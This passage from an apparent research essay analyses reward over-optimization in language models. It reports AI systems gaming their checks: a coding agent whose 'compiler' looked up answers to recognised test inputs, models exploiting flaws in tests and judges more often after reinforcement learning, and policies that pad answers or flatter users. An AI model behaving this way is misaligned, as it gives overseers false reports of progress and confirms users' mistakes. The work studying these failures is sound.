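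*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of the third kind. A training run collapsed into short, empty opening phrases, which a judge model with 72 billion parameters accepted as correct answers. Adding 20,000 labelled examples of such openings to a judge's training data nearly eliminated the error, even on phrases that weren't among the examples.

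### What a gold model leaves out

Writing G for the gold score, the proxy's full error splits into two parts:

U − V = (U − G) + (G − V).

Experiments with gold models measure only the first bracket, U − G. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers, that shared preference cancels out, and a policy can pad its answers without lowering its gold score. The risk is considerable because the gold model usually labels the proxy's training data, and the two often come from the same model family.

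Gold models are also far from perfect on ordinary text. The 8-billion-parameter gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) correctly predicts 75.2% of people's choices. Some of the errors reflect disagreement between people rather than mistakes by the model. But the figure is for ordinary pairs of responses, and the gold model may be less accurate on the responses that optimization favours, for the same reasons as the proxy. Many experiments also apply little optimization pressure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model and stops at 405 draws, or 5 nats.

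Errors shared by the proxy and gold models make the curves understate the harm from optimization, but a gold model's errors can also overstate it. If the gold model underrates unusual but good responses, its score may fall while quality holds steady. Only human judgment or an objective test of the answers can show how quality changed.

Human ratings confirm that the decline is real, not just a difference between two reward models' scores. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize text, and its summaries got worse by human judgment when the policy over-optimized the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites their work for text that scores very highly under the reward model but badly with human raters. This result doesn't show where the peak lies for current systems, which use much larger reward models and more data.

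### Length and flattery

Wordiness and sycophancy, two familiar faults of chat models, show how a proxy's error can depend on the target. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reward models reduce complicated preferences to a single score, which reflects easily recognized features, such as length and agreement with the user, better than it reflects accuracy. These features are also easier to produce than better reasoning.

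The relationship between length and quality changes sign during optimization. A length bonus mostly rewards good answers until the policy starts padding. After that, extra words increase the reward model's error and make the answer slightly worse.

When a reward model favors flattery, the effect of optimizing against it depends on the prompt. Suppose a chat model answers 80% of questions correctly. The user suggests the right answer in 90% of prompts and a wrong one in 10%, and the reward model always prefers agreement. Hard optimization raises accuracy to 100% on the first group of prompts and lowers it to zero on the second. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the model now confirms every mistaken belief. A developer would notice this only by measuring the two groups separately. The second group may matter most to a user who relies on the model to catch mistakes.

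### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace the reward model with a language model that judges the responses. These judges can apply knowledge that a small reward model lacks, but their accuracy on a fixed test is still a poor guide to what happens when a policy optimizes against them.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge that agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Half of the smaller judges reasoned before answering, and the others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But policies trained on the verdicts of judges that answered directly reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

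The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge declined most sharply. Its gold Elo rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual reading of Elo ratings, the gold judge would choose the earlier policy's stories over the later one's about 85% of the time. A version of the same reasoning judge with no training on story preferences produced a policy rated 542 at that step. The policy trained with the direct judge of the same size peaked at 961.

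Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. All the ratings come from one gold judge, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

A policy can exploit a judge without moving far from its starting point. Wahi describes a system in which a small change to the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The target did not change, so the only harm was a false report of progress.

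### Pass-or-fail checkers

For code and mathematics, developers can often replace both reward models and judges with an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests. The reward is then 1 or 0, so heavy tails are no more of a concern than with a clipped reward. The remaining risk is that a wrong answer passes the check.

Suppose the reference policy has probability p of giving a right answer that passes and probability w of giving a wrong answer that looks right and so passes. The ideal policy under a vanishing KL penalty gives only passing answers, in their original proportions, so a share p/(p + w) of its answers is right. On an easy task with p = 10% and w = 2%, 83% of the answers are right after optimization. On a hard task with p = 0.1% and the same w, fewer than 5% are right.

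Accuracy has gone up in both cases, but whether the target has gone up depends on how bad it is for a wrong answer to pass. If a right answer is worth 1, an answer that fails the test is worth 0, and a wrong answer that passes is worth −h, the expected target is p − hw before optimization and (p − hw)/(p + w) afterwards. Optimization divides the expected target by p + w, which is less than 1, so it helps if p exceeds hw and does harm if p is less than hw. It does harm on the easy task only if h is above 5, but on the hard task it does harm whenever h is above 1/20.

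This arithmetic fits a finding in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which placed detectable exploits in text-based games and tested five recent models. Most of the models used the exploits more often as tasks got harder. When a model kept its memory from one game to the next, it tended to continue cheating once it had started, which the formula doesn't capture. Real training may not keep the original proportions either. If wrong answers that pass are easier to learn than right ones, their share can grow further, because both earn the same reward.

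*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test results can overstate the quality of large programs. Coding agents were given 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" recognized the test inputs and looked up the answers.

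The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though the relationship was loose. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Giving agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

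Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but an honest agent would also have a gap if it failed to connect its features properly. The gap also doesn't measure loss relative to the baseline. An agent that passes all the visible tests and half the hidden ones has a gap of 50 points, but it has still achieved far more than the unfinished code it started from. A gap of 100 points means the program passes every visible test and no hidden one, so it is no better than the baseline on this measure, and it could be worse if someone relies on it.

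### Sudden drops in capable agents

In most of the experiments on chat models, the target declined gradually. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found more abrupt changes in agents. They wrote nine imperfect proxies for four simulated tasks and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing neural network size. In five of the nine cases the target fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at some level of capability.

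The drops came from changes in strategy. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy counted harm to health and the economy but ignored political harm. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before visible signs of infection. This kept both infections and restrictions low on average, but the target penalized the early restrictions as politically harmful. In a traffic simulation like the one described earlier, only the large networks learned to stop cars from merging onto the highway.

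The count of five depends on the chosen targets. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the target was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who cares more about cost than health. Two of the four cases without a decline came from a video game in which the more capable agents also scored better on the target.

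The correlation between proxy and target gave little warning of the damage. It was positive in most cases, even among runs of the fully trained agents. This correlation reflects variation within one strategy, while the damage came from switching to another. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network, but each method they tested did little better than chance on at least one task.

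The difference between gradual and sudden declines may come partly from averaging. A chat model's score is an average over thousands of unrelated prompts. Even if its answer to each prompt switches abruptly from good to bad, the switches happen at different points in the optimization, so the average changes smoothly. An agent with a single task has nothing to average over. The smooth curves for chat models therefore don't show that an agent's performance would decline gradually enough for someone to notice and stop optimizing.

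Greater capability made matters worse in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but this has not held consistently for language models. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems designed to allow cheating, found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less. It found no clear trend over time and could not rule out that cheating had simply moved to harder problems. But in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested models in small grid worlds with hidden safety objectives, models with up to 14 billion parameters scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the task.

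Training seems to matter as well as capability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one of its eight settings, a model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and an invented summary would pass the automatic check. Models exploited such flaws between 32% and 170% more often after the training. The increase averaged 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with it, which may reflect the large share of coding problems in the training. Part of the increase came from greater ability, because some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before the training. Letting models reason for longer had only a weak effect. Offering them a way to give up, or telling them not to exploit the flaw,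 substantially reduced cheating but didn't end it.

### From chat models to long-running agents

The evidence is strongest for chat-style reward models under ordinary optimization pressure, meaning a few nats of KL divergence or up to a few hundred draws. Their scores look light-tailed on realistic text, so a policy probably can't exploit rare, enormous rewards while keeping KL divergence near zero. Most measured curves in this range rise, flatten or lose part of their gain. Where the target falls below the baseline, as on the short programs, a test on a few dozen labelled problems can often reveal the drop. Light tails don't explain the mild results, though, because they are also present in some of the failures. A better explanation is that the proxy still correctly ranks most of the responses that this much optimization can reach.

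We should be less confident about chat models under much stronger optimization pressure, because the samples and searches cover only a tiny part of the possible text, gold models may share their proxies' errors, and few published curves rely on human ratings. The average can also hide a serious loss on a minority of prompts, as in the flattery example. The evidence supports continuing to optimize while someone measures the target, but gives much less support for optimizing until the proxy stops improving.

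Nobody has yet shown that the loss stays bounded for agents that work for hours or days. Benchmarks measure how often agents cheat or how far their visible scores exceed their hidden ones, which shows that agents can satisfy a proxy in unintended ways. They don't measure how the value of an agent's work changes as optimization increases, and they rarely count effects outside the task. In the cyberattack that METR investigated, the main damage was outside what the test scored. A comparable measurement for agents would require increasing the optimization pressure step by step and comparing the full consequences, including side effects, with those of leaving the agent switched off.
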